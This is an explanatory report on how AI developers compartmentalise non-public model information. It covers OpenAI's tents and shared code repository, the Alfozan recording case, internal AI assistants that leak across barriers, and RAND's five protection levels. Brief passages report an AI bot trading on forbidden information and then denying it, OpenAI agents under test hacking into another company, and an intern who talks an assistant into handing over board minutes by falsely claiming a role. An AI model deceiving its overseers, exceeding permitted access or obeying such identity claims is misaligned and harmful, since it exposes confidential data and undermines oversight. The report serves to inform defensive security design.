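# Information firewalls inside AI developers: who may see and use non-public model information

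## What AI developers keep non-public, and why

An information barrier, or firewall, is a set of rules and technical controls that stops information passing between groups inside an organisation. Banks keep one between the staff who advise companies on mergers and the staff who trade shares, and law firms and armies use them too. Companies that build large AI models face a similar problem because their employees work every day with facts about unreleased models that rival firms, foreign governments and investors would pay to learn, and few employees need all of those facts.

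Non-public model information means anything about a developer's models that the developer has not released. The five kinds are model weights, details of who can access them, algorithmic insights, evaluation results and launch plans. They differ in form, how easily they leak and how long they stay valuable, so a control that works for one kind may do nothing for another.

### Five kinds of information

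Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model, the download was about 1.56 terabytes even when compressed, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. Nobody can memorise that much data or pass it on in conversation, and stealing it takes time if the connection is slow. At an illustrative cap of 10 megabits per second, a copy would take about two weeks. For this reason, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limits the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. Stolen weights are useful immediately, but their value falls as better models appear, and they stop being secret once the developer publishes them, as Moonshot did.

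Weight-access details are facts about which people, systems and credentials can reach the weights, and how the developer guards them. A name, an account or a server's location is short enough to send in a text message, and an observant colleague could piece some of these details together from a staff directory. Anthropic has disclosed that access to its weights requires authorisation from two people. This reveals the type of safeguard, but a thief who also knew the two people's names would know whom to bribe. Unusually, the developer can deliberately make much of this information useless by changing the credentials or moving the system.

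An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that makes models better or cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that some insights take a few sentences to explain and others fill tens of thousands of lines of code. The same insight often exists in code, in a document and in several engineers' memories, so securing one copy does little to protect the others. Its advantage may last weeks or years, depending on how soon the field overtakes it or another team finds it independently. A thief needs computing power, data and engineers to exploit an insight, but can then apply it to every later model.

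People carry insights with them when they change jobs. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, a note by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk for clients of the law firm Fenwick, cites several recent disputes over departing employees. It advises AI companies to check the system logs of people who leave and to ask new hires from competitors to confirm that they bring no confidential material.

Evaluation results are findings about what a model can do or how it behaves, including any dangerous capabilities. The full record may run to thousands of test transcripts, but the main findings are easy to pass on because they usually fit in a sentence. Launch plans, which consist of names, dates and draft announcements, are also easy to pass on. Both normally lose their value once the developer publishes them, but a finding about a weakness stays useful to attackers until someone fixes the weakness.

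One accident in March 2026 exposed information of both kinds. Fortune (2026) found a draft blog post about an unreleased Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, in a data store that anyone could search. Quartz reported that a researcher who examined the store at Fortune's request counted nearly 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic blamed a configuration error in an external content management tool. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the draft described much higher test scores than any earlier model and existed in two versions with different product names. Days later, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Neither report describes a thief or a disloyal employee. Restricting which staff could read the Mythos draft would not have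 prevented the leak, because the store was open to the public.

### Compartments, access rules and use rules

A compartment is a defined body of information with its own list of authorised people. The list follows the need-to-know principle, which means people see only what their own work requires. Both ideas come from government secrecy, and NIST, the US standards agency, keeps official definitions of them. Its glossary entry *need-to-know* describes a decision, by someone who already holds the information, that a particular recipient requires it to carry out official duties. Under that definition, seniority and good character are not enough to justify access.

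NIST also describes compartmentalisation as a "nonhierarchical" way to group information. Grades such as Secret and Top Secret are hierarchical, and on their own they would let anyone with the highest clearance read everything in the lower grades. Compartments restrict access regardless of grade, so two equally trusted engineers of the same rank may each work on a project that the other cannot see.

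Rules about information come in two types. Access rules govern who may see it, and use rules govern what people may do with information they already have. A school exam needs both. The teacher enforces an access rule by locking the paper in a cupboard so that pupils cannot read it. But the teacher who wrote the paper already knows the questions, so the school also needs a use rule that forbids her to coach her own son on them.

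The same distinction between access rules and use rules applies inside an AI company. Counihan and colleagues recommend "least privilege", an access rule under which employees can reach only the datasets, code and systems that their role requires. A ban on trading on a launch date before the announcement is a use rule, like those in insider trading law. Software can enforce an access rule before anything goes wrong, without anyone watching. A use rule binds people who already know the secret, so it relies on their honesty and on somebody checking afterwards.

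### Three purposes, three boundaries

Developers have three main reasons to limit who can see and use non-public model information: to prevent theft by rivals or states, to keep anyone from using it for private gain, and to keep conflicting duties separate.

Theft is the reason for secrecy that gets the most attention. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the device in a USB port behind a television about two days after it was installed. Meetings in the room often dealt with proprietary research, product plans, technical progress and the company's work with governments, and the engineer had no authority to attend them. He allegedly asked a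 workplace tool about meeting rooms, calendars and the whereabouts of executives, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. If the allegation is right, less protected information about the building helped him find the confidential conversations.

The case remains an allegation. OpenAI told CBS News that it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, and National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* adds that authorities have not publicly established any foreign government's involvement. In another case, a San Francisco jury in January 2026 convicted a former Google employee who had faced charges of stealing thousands of pages about Google's AI technology on behalf of China, according to NDTV's *OpenAI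 Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Both men worked for the companies involved, so keeping outsiders out would not have stopped them. To guard against theft by employees, a developer has to restrict access to each body of information so that most of its staff cannot see it.

An employee who organises a launch needs to know its date, so a developer can't prevent her from profiting privately by withholding it. The developer instead needs a rule that she may use the date for her work but not to buy shares or place bets before the public hears of it, and someone to check her trades. The temptation may grow if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Both plan very large initial public offerings, according to NDTV, and their staff would then hold information that bears on the price of their own employer's shares.

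Conflicting duties can cause trouble even when nobody steals information or trades on it. For example, a developer's sales staff might learn a client's confidential product plans while its engineers build a competing product, or one team might have to judge whether a model is safe to release after another has promised customers a date. In these cases the firewall separates two particular groups, even though everyone in both may be trustworthy, and it may hardly matter what the rest of the company knows.

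These boundaries can differ even for a single finding. Suppose that two weeks before a launch, evaluators discover that the new model is very good at helping attackers break into computers. To prevent theft, the developer limits the finding to the evaluators, the engineers who must fix the model and the executives who will decide about the launch. To prevent private gain, it forbids those same people to trade or bet on a delay. The finding gives no reason to extend this ban to colleagues who don't know about it. To keep duties separate, the developer excludes the launch team from the evaluators' deliberations until the evaluators reach a conclusion, even though the launch team will have to hear that conclusion and could keep it secret. A developer that considers only theft will leave evaluators free to bet on the delay, and may leave launch managers free to pressure them.

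### How much employees know that outsiders do not

Information barriers are only worthwhile if the information they protect is valuable. An essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tries to quantify the advantage of working inside an AI company and casts some doubt on how valuable that information is.

In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck estimates how useful the private information that normally comes with a job at a leading AI company would be to him. He compares it with a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know some number of months from now, and asks how far ahead the ball would have to see for the two to be equally useful for making AI go well. His guess is 2.5 months. The median view among the AI company staff he has asked is similar, though he is unsure of the figure and would like someone to run a proper survey.

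The figure is low partly because employees do not see everything either. They learn their own company's secrets but, apart from rumours, have to wait for news of competitors. Companies also restrict some projects to certain staff, so a new hire does not get access to everything. Even so, Buck thinks that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher like himself and the company's chief executive.

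He thinks the inside knowledge that helps employees most is about safety practice: how companies train current models to behave, which problems come up and how they prevent misuse. Very little is public about how the leading companies do character training, which shapes a model's personality. He thinks early knowledge of capabilities matters less now than it once would have. OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run about seven months before releasing the model, and it kept o1, an early model built to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months. Competition has since pushed companies to release models soon after testing them. Anthropic had not released Mythos when he wrote, but it published evaluation results one month after it began using the model internally.

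Buck ranks algorithmic insights last. He doubts that the companies have much "secret sauce", mainly because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones despite less computing power and worse data. This evidence is weaker than it appears, as he concedes in a footnote, because developers of open-weight models probably relied heavily on distillation (training on the outputs of stronger models), so the gap in technique may be larger than the gap in performance. He also names some secrets that did matter. For example, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training data to its performance, before DeepMind published them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues disagree with Buck, arguing that algorithmic insights "can confer substantial commercial and strategic advantages" and that unauthorised disclosure could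 erode a technological lead.

Much of this disagreement seems to come from measuring the value of non-public information in different ways. Buck is measuring how much it would help a well-connected safety researcher, who talks to company staff all the time and occasionally hears what sound to him like leaks of important proprietary information. The gap must be wider for someone without those contacts. A rival would measure the research it no longer had to do, and a trader needs to be ahead of the market by only a day. A lead of 2.5 months could be a minor inconvenience to Buck and still be plenty for either of them.

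He also thinks the lead will probably shrink for a while, then grow if one company uses its own AI to speed up research and gets far enough ahead that it no longer needs to release models promptly. Regulation might counter this. A California law, SB-53, already requires companies to report to the state every three months on the risks of models they use internally. He worries that companies will be most secretive when outsiders most need to know what is going on. Barriers inside a company could add to that problem, because employees can't warn anyone about risks they never learn of.

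The case for any particular barrier depends on its details, and the same questions apply in an AI company, a bank or a weapons laboratory. What does the barrier protect, and from whom? Who has access, and did somebody choose them by name or did they get it by default? How does a person get permission to cross, and what record does the crossing leave? How much does the barrier slow work, and what errors get through that a colleague on the other side would have caught?

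## OpenAI's project tents and shared code repository

Since 2024, OpenAI has placed some research projects in compartments called tents, and only staff admitted to a project may discuss it. But it also kept most of its code in one shared repository, where, according to people familiar with its practices, employees could read technical details of projects they did not work on. Restricting discussion does little to protect a project if other employees can look up the same information, and internal AI assistants have made looking things up much easier.

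### How the tents work

The Financial Times reported on the tents in July 2025, citing several unnamed people close to the company. The Romanian newspaper România liberă, which relayed the story, said OpenAI had introduced the tents the previous summer. OpenAI must formally "read in" an employee, a phrase from government secrecy, before she may see a project's material or talk about it. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that even senior staff are walled off from one another, depending on the project.

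The best-known tent was for o1, the early reasoning model codenamed Strawberry. Employees had to check that a colleague was on the project's team before discussing Strawberry with them, according to România liberă. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the restrictions also applied to code and data.

The duty to check is an access rule that software cannot enforce. Software can lock a folder, but in a corridor conversation the rule depends on the speaker remembering to ask. OpenAI still had good reason to impose it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count casual conversations, conference presentations and social occasions among the major ways employees accidentally reveal insights, and they think technical controls alone cannot deal with the problem.

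One person told the Financial Times that access at OpenAI "got very tight – you either had everything or nothing." Under such a rule, if an engineer who runs the company's computing clusters needs to know how much memory a secret model will take, the project's leaders can either give her access to everything, which adds one more person who could leak the method, or leave her to guess. The same person said that OpenAI had since begun to give more people access to the parts they need while keeping them out of others. This is closer to need-to-know access, but it takes more administration because someone has to divide the project into parts, keep an access list for each, and correct the lists when people change jobs.

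Staff complained about the tents' effect on their work. SiliconANGLE reports that the tents made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, and City AM reports that they frustrated some teams. The complaints are good evidence that employees noticed a slowdown, but neither outlet names a delayed project or says how long any delay lasted.

The tents cannot stop a rival from distilling a model that has already been publicly released. The Financial Times' sources said that OpenAI sped up its security work after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that OpenAI accused it of building by distillation. The tents were already several months old by then. OpenAI said that it was not responding to any particular breach.

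Around the same time, OpenAI took other measures that guard against different threats. It installed fingerprint scanners at sensitive laboratories, blocked unapproved internet connections from internal systems, and moved some systems offline. It is unclear how much it moved, as SiliconANGLE reports portions of the infrastructure and România liberă reports most of the company's proprietary technology. Keeping a machine offline makes it hard to send files out of the building, but doesn't stop an employee who has a login from reading about someone else's project.

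### One repository for most of the code

In November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that the company stored most of its code in a "monorepo", a single repository shared by many projects. Software companies often use monorepos so that engineers can reuse one another's work and change a common component everywhere at once. The five people said anyone with access to OpenAI's code could also see the details underlying many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own job.

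An engineer who reads a model's training code may learn the algorithmic insights behind the model, even when the weights are stored elsewhere. Repositories also normally record who changed each file and when, so a reader can work out who is on a project team and how active the team has been.

The company's documents were widely available too. In the past OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace messaging service. OpenAI and one of the five sources say the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. A hacker broke into the company's systems in 2023 and stole information about GPT-4. According to OpenAI, the intruder got no further than Slack channels that all its staff could read. If so, the intrusion was limited, but every employee could have read the same details, which suggests why the company needed to restrict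 access.

The Indian Express reported that some staff had been warning about such problems since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They took their concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after the hack. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense.

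Machine learning grew out of universities, where scientists discuss their work freely. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture because it attracts researchers and helps them come up with ideas. In late October 2026 a startup, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records.

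Most of the criticism of OpenAI comes from anonymous sources, and people who left unhappy may remember the worst, but one event gives it some independent support. The security firm Hacktron AI says that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and gained access to internal systems, including the shared code repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. An outsider who steals an employee's account can see whatever that employee can see, so each stolen account exposes more when a company gives its employees broad access.

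A month later Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents under test hacked into another AI company, had also happened in July, and either event might have prompted the move. The one-quarter figure comes from a single source. If it is right, it gives some idea of how much other work had to be set aside to put up barriers late.

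OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, including the weights. This reply and the five sources' claim that the shared repository exposed sensitive projects could both be true if OpenAI separated only its *most* sensitive work and its critics would have separated more. Some of the separate repositories presumably belong to the tents. Nobody outside can settle the matter without knowing which projects were in the shared repository and which were kept separate. The assurance about weights is welcome but has little bearing on techniques that a reader could learn from ordinary code.

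### How an internal AI assistant gets round a barrier

Reuters observed that the monorepo's density and complexity may once have deterred some would-be attackers. An employee with access to millions of lines of code could not read them all, so granting access carelessly did limited harm. AI agents can now sift through that much material, which makes the same carelessness much more serious.

When an employee asks a typical internal assistant a question, a search system looks through the company's documents, messages and code for passages that seem relevant. A language model then receives the question and those passages and writes an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles (2026) point out in *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* that the answer may contain data the employee has no authority to see, because the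 search system may have access to material that the employee does not.

Norris and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Cravath, imagine an intern who tells his company's new AI assistant that he is a board member preparing for a meeting and asks for the current strategic priorities. The assistant replies with a list of acquisition targets from old board minutes. This happens because the company both connected the assistant to the minutes and let it accept a user's typed claim as proof of identity.

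People can still infer restricted information when every permission is correct. An engineer outside a tent might want to know when a secret model will launch. The announcement is restricted, but anyone in the company can see that the press team has booked a studio for a certain Tuesday, that the translators have a deadline the Friday before, and that the operations staff have reserved extra servers from that week. The engineer could work out the date by hand in a few days if she knew where to look. An assistant can do it in seconds in reply to one question, and whoever set the permissions on the calendar had no reason to think it revealed a launch date.

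Banks face a version of this. In *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a note from the law firm Skadden, Michael, Griswold and colleagues call it cross-deal contamination. AI agents put data from several matters in a shared knowledge base, and can then infer relationships or retrieve confidential material across matters that were meant to be kept apart. Agents that act on a company's systems, instead of only answering questions, create another route to restricted information. Such an agent may need its own accounts, and if these have more access than an employee's accounts, the employee can use that access by giving the agent a task.

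All of this works against the purpose of compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want to reduce both the number of places where an insight is kept and the number of people with complete knowledge of it, and their five levels of protection get stricter about this from the second level up. A company-wide assistant with broad access tends to increase both numbers, because its search index may hold another copy of the insight and anyone allowed to question it can get closer to complete knowledge.

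Instructing the assistant to keep secrets is weak protection. Michael and colleagues cite a 2023 British study in which an AI bot reportedly traded on information it had been told not to use, then denied it when questioned. They acknowledge that newer models may be less likely to do this. Still, a model cannot repeat a document it never received, so controlling what it receives is safer than relying on it to withhold information.

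### The charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan

A pending criminal case contains allegations about this route. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, in October 2026 over the recorder in an executive conference room. Alfozan, a Saudi national and permanent resident of the United States, joined the company in July 2025.

Besides asking about rooms and calendars, Alfozan allegedly used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documentation about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. He also tried to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, according to the court filing that Reuters described in The Indian Express. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, identifies the tool as Codex, an OpenAI product. Prosecutors say he repeatedly asked it about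 OpenAI's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. After ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September, he allegedly sought details of the meeting and related internal context, such as Slack messages. Investigators also reported access to a folder named "Saudi Gov Docs", according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

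None of these reports says that the tool returned a document that Alfozan's own permissions should have kept from him. If the allegations are true, either the tool searched more widely than he could have himself, or his permissions were wide enough for an engineer to follow executives' travel and meetings. The two cases need different remedies. The allegations about the tool concern meetings and travel, not research.

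The complaint attributes the prompts about building the recorder to a chatbot account associated with his wife, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). The prompts asked about capturing audio and encrypting a memory card, among other things. News' *Former OpenAI engineer booked flight to Saudi Arabia before arrest* (2026) reports that prosecutors do not accuse his wife of an offence or allege that she typed the prompts.

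Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to illegal interception of oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His lawyers call him an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, and argue that the government has shown no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence. OpenAI's investigation recovered no files from the recorder's memory card, but prosecutors said in a filing on 23 November that they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September, many of them about what may be trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

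Magistrate Judge Alex Tse denied Alfozan bail on 19 October. Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* reports that Tse doubted whether Alfozan would be risking anything of his own, because the Saudi consulate had offered to put up the full bond. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and remarked that there was "no spy story" at that point, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Prosecutors had told the court a week earlier that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, but at the hearing they said that they had found trade-secret material on his computer. The next day they asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a hearing on the request was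 due on 3 December. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

### Four remedies, and what each leaves open

A company can limit an assistant's search to documents the asker could open herself. Norris and colleagues recommend that access to AI tools match existing limits on the underlying data. In practice, the employee signs in, the assistant passes her verified identity to the search system, and, before the language model receives anything, the search system discards every passage she isn't allowed to read. The filtering comes first because restricted passages could still influence the model's answer even if it were instructed to omit them. Under this design, the imaginary intern would get nothing from the board minutes, whatever he claimed to be.

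This remedy restricts access only as well as the permissions it copies. If anyone with code access can read the whole monorepo, the assistant would show any of them details of unrelated projects. A company therefore has to fix its permissions before it turns the assistant on, which may be much more work than installing it. Matching permissions also doesn't address facts that are harmless separately but revealing together, and it doesn't protect against someone who has stolen an employee's account, as the Hacktron researchers say they did.

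Separate indexes give stronger protection. An index is the catalogue a search system builds in advance to find passages quickly. A single faulty filter on a shared index can expose every project. If each tent has its own index, the error affects only one project, and queries from outside the tent never reach its material. Michael and colleagues suggest that financial firms separate data by deal team, encrypt restricted data separately, and limit which models and users can reach it. They also warn firms to check that employees on one side of a barrier cannot use an AI model on the other.

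Some information about a project still remains outside its tent, however. Room bookings, travel plans and requests for computing power usually stay in the general index because people across the company need them, and Alfozan's alleged searches were largely for this kind of information. An employee who belongs to two tents can also carry material from one to the other. Separate indexes also recreate the problem that staff complained about with the tents. An engineer can no longer ask the assistant whether another team has already solved her problem, which is one of its more useful functions.

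Query logs help with misuse by people who have permission. A useful log records who asked, when, which documents the search system retrieved and what the assistant answered. Michael and colleagues ask whether compliance staff can review such records. A reviewer who notices that one engineer has asked about six unrelated projects in a week can ask him why.

But a log can help prevent a leak only if someone reads it in time. In the Alfozan case, staff found the recorder during a routine check, according to Antena 3, and OpenAI identified a suspect afterwards. His alleged queries have since become evidence, but no published account reports that they alerted OpenAI. In September, the alleged questions about a visit by Saudi officials might have looked like ordinary interest, because he was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and was active in circles connecting Silicon Valley and Saudi Arabia.

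A company that reacts by watching staff from particular countries more closely will treat many loyal people unfairly. City AM noted concerns about xenophobia in high-trust technology jobs when it reported on the tents, and Alfozan's lawyer has urged people not to make assumptions based on his nationality. Reviewers would do better to compare each query with the asker's role. A log covers only the company's own tools, so it would have missed the prompts from the account associated with Alfozan's wife. And since the log contains questions and answers about secret projects, the company has to restrict access to it too.

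Keeping restricted material out of the training data of shared models addresses a leak that the other measures cannot. Permissions control access to documents, but training adjusts a model's weights to capture patterns in the data, leaving no separate document in the model to restrict. Norris and colleagues warn that sensitive training data may reappear in a model's answers, potentially word for word, and that a model can be difficult to "untrain". They advise companies to examine the data before training and to consider using public or artificially generated data instead.

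The ban does not affect retrieval, so a company that adopts it still needs the permission filter. Nor does it help with models that have already learned from restricted files. It can also fail indirectly if the company trains on employees' conversations with the assistant, because people who work in a tent will mention their project when they ask for help. The ban has a further drawback for an AI developer, whose unpublished research may be just what would make an assistant useful to its researchers. The developer could train a separate model for each tent, but it would then have to guard each model as closely as the documents used to train it.

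## RAND's five levels of separation for research findings

Whether a measure like OpenAI's tents is strict enough depends on whom the company wants to keep out, because a barrier that stops a hobbyist hacker may not stop an intelligence service. In their July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection for algorithmic insights and match each to a class of attacker. They describe what a company would probably have to do to protect a particular insight against a particular kind of adversary, but they do not tell developers which level to choose.

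### Why compartments come first

RAND's earlier work on model weights (2024) advised developers to keep every copy on a few guarded and monitored systems. That framework bans weights from laptops starting at its second level, which rules out many kinds of attack. No similar rule could work for insights, because researchers also carry them in their heads.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for a company to guard only its few most valuable ideas, because they see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. The mechanism is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

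RAND concludes that a company has to assume some leaks and use compartments to limit what each one reveals. It calls this a compromise. It would prefer to centralise insights the way developers can centralise weights, but thinks that would be extremely difficult.

They also say that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that pace, a secret technique that halves the computing power needed is worth roughly eight months of the field's progress, unless someone else discovers it sooner.

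The report lists 44 ways to steal an insight. Thirty-eight come from the work on weights, and most of the six new ones involve watching or talking to people. They include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, learning from former employees, and elicitation, in which a spy draws out information through seemingly innocent conversation. Another is surveillance inside the building, for example with a hidden recorder, as in the Alfozan case.

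### Five classes of attacker

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take their classes of attacker from the 2024 report. Each class describes the resources behind a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to resist | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
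| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups on standard operations | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders have far less money than a criminal syndicate, but they already have access. The two are in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment, though some of the measures differ.

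The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 3 also does everything in levels 1 and 2. Each level builds on the matching protections for weights, though a company may choose different levels for weights and insights. It might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought thieves were more likely to want the weights.

RAND does not guarantee that any of the levels will stop an attack. It expects a system at levels 1 to 4 to "likely thwart" attackers of the matching class, or most of them. It says only that level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

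The budgets may also be going out of date, because they measure attackers in people, months and dollars. The Hacktron team that reached OpenAI's shared repository, for example, was three people with an AI model. If such tools keep improving, a small team may soon be able to do what once took a syndicate.

### Dr. Chen's question

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how the levels differ by following one request through an imaginary AI company, FrontierOrg. Its training process team has developed a secret recipe, a combination of techniques and settings that reaches a given level of capability with far less computing power than competitors use. Dr. Chen works on the data curation team, which is deciding what data to prioritise next. She needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data, but she doesn't need the recipe itself.

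With no controls, Dr. Chen shares the full recipe, including its settings and the analysis behind it, with a colleague on the training team by pasting it into a Slack channel that dozens of employees can read. The colleague downloads it to her laptop. An attacker who gets into the account of anyone in the channel obtains an insight worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs. FrontierOrg has no record of who opened the file and cannot find out how many copies exist.

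**Level 1** adds ordinary security, such as a second proof of identity at login and encrypted, logged messages, but it doesn't divide information into compartments. Dr. Chen messages her colleague on the company's platform, then opens the training team's repository and reads the whole recipe. An attacker who controls her account can read it too, along with every other team's insights. The people who described OpenAI's shared repository to Reuters complained about something similar, at least for the code stored there.

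**Level 2** introduces informal need-to-know, so Dr. Chen can no longer open the training team's repository by default. She asks her manager, who contacts the head of the training team. The head sends a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data. An attacker who takes over her account gets that summary and her own team's material, but not the recipe.

This level also includes role-based permissions, encrypted disks, security training and a proper procedure for departing staff. But what Dr. Chen learns still depends on one manager's judgement, and a team leader in a hurry might forward the whole document.

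**Level 3** turns this habit into a formal system. The training team's compartment gets the codeword ALPINE and the data team's gets SUMMIT. The words describe nothing, so staff can use them in emails and support tickets without revealing what either team does, and the company treats the key to the codewords as a secret too. Each compartment has a list of named members, which the company's login software enforces, and members sign a confidentiality agreement specific to it. (One overview in the report places the lists at level 2, but the main text and the detailed specification place them here.)

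Dr. Chen now needs approval from the owner of ALPINE. An ALPINE researcher then writes a summary that describes the data's effect but leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings. The summary goes through a logged channel, and the monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. An attacker who controls her account gets only the summary, even if he has taken over the rest of SUMMIT's systems. If he uses her name to request material from several compartments, the unusual pattern should set off another alert.

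**Level 4** gives each compartment its own encryption keys. Two authorised members of ALPINE must approve Dr. Chen's request. A specially secured system then re-encrypts the summary with SUMMIT's key and adds a hidden mark unique to her copy. When she uses the summary in her own document, the operating system labels that document and applies the same export restrictions to it.

According to the authors, an attacker who controlled every SUMMIT server would learn "nothing about ALPINE". Dr. Chen's summary is on those servers, so they presumably mean that the attacker would learn nothing beyond what the summary contains. If the summary later turns up at a competitor, its mark shows who received it and when.

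A thief could defeat a hidden mark by retyping the text, so level 4 also includes canary traps. The company gives people slightly different versions of a secret, such as a recipe with one altered setting, and watches for any of them to appear outside. This works even if the thief memorises the recipe and writes it down later. In research, though, an honest colleague might run an expensive experiment with the altered setting.

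At **Level 5**, ALPINE and SUMMIT occupy isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping. Nobody can belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and anyone who moves between them must first wait out a cooling-off period.

Dr. Chen cannot ask anyone in ALPINE because she doesn't know who works there. She sends her question through an administrative office whose staff may handle the request but not its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers prepare the summary and a security officer reviews it. Staff then hand it over on a removable drive at a fixed point, under a two-person rule, and wipe the drive afterwards. An attacker in her account still gets the summary, but no network connects SUMMIT to ALPINE, so to get the recipe he would have to recruit someone inside ALPINE or break into its building.

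### What the stricter levels add

From level 2 upwards, Dr. Chen receives roughly the same information, and so does an attacker who has just taken over her account. The levels differ mainly in how much more he can get. At level 2 he could pose as Dr. Chen and ask the head of the training team for a little more detail, and a friendly message might be enough. At level 3 the owner of ALPINE has to agree and the software records the transfer, and at level 4 he has to deceive two people. A company that worries mostly about stolen passwords may therefore get much of the benefit from level 2, with little added burden. The higher levels are meant for a patient attacker who keeps trying.

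The summary also avoids the all-or-nothing access that OpenAI's tents once imposed. But the writer inside the compartment has to understand what the reader outside needs. Suppose the recipe works well only if somebody first removes near-duplicate documents from the data, and the writer forgets to mention this. Dr. Chen might notice the step in the code at level 1, but from level 2 onwards she would have to know to ask about it. A follow-up question takes one message at level 1, but at level 5 it means another round of drafting, review and hand delivery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how long an exchange takes at any level.

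Separating ALPINE from SUMMIT also does little to stop a disloyal member of ALPINE. RAND acknowledges that a spy hired by the company, or an employee recruited by a foreign service, can still take what his own compartment holds. Level 4 adds exit searches and requires two people to be present for access to the most sensitive insights. Researchers who leave still know what they learned, however, and RAND notes that they may not recognise that some of it is a company secret.

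Smaller compartments would limit what each person could take, but they would also put more employees in Dr. Chen's position, with questions that only another compartment can answer. The report leaves the boundaries to each company but suggests, for example, separating new model designs from methods of processing data, or general techniques from those that apply to dangerous capabilities. The second split would let a developer share most of its research fairly freely and keep the strictest rules for a small part.

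### Where the costs begin

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that levels 1 and 2 impose little burden and that many AI developers may already meet them. They expect the burden to become noticeable at level 3, where researchers can no longer use their own laptops or phones for research and need special permission to use USB drives. The company also screens new hires for sensitive jobs, randomly checks desks and devices, and runs software that looks for unusual behaviour. They compare these measures with what defence contractors and firms in other sensitive industries already do.

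Level 3 is still a large project. For weights alone, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls, designed for companies to put in place within six to twelve months.

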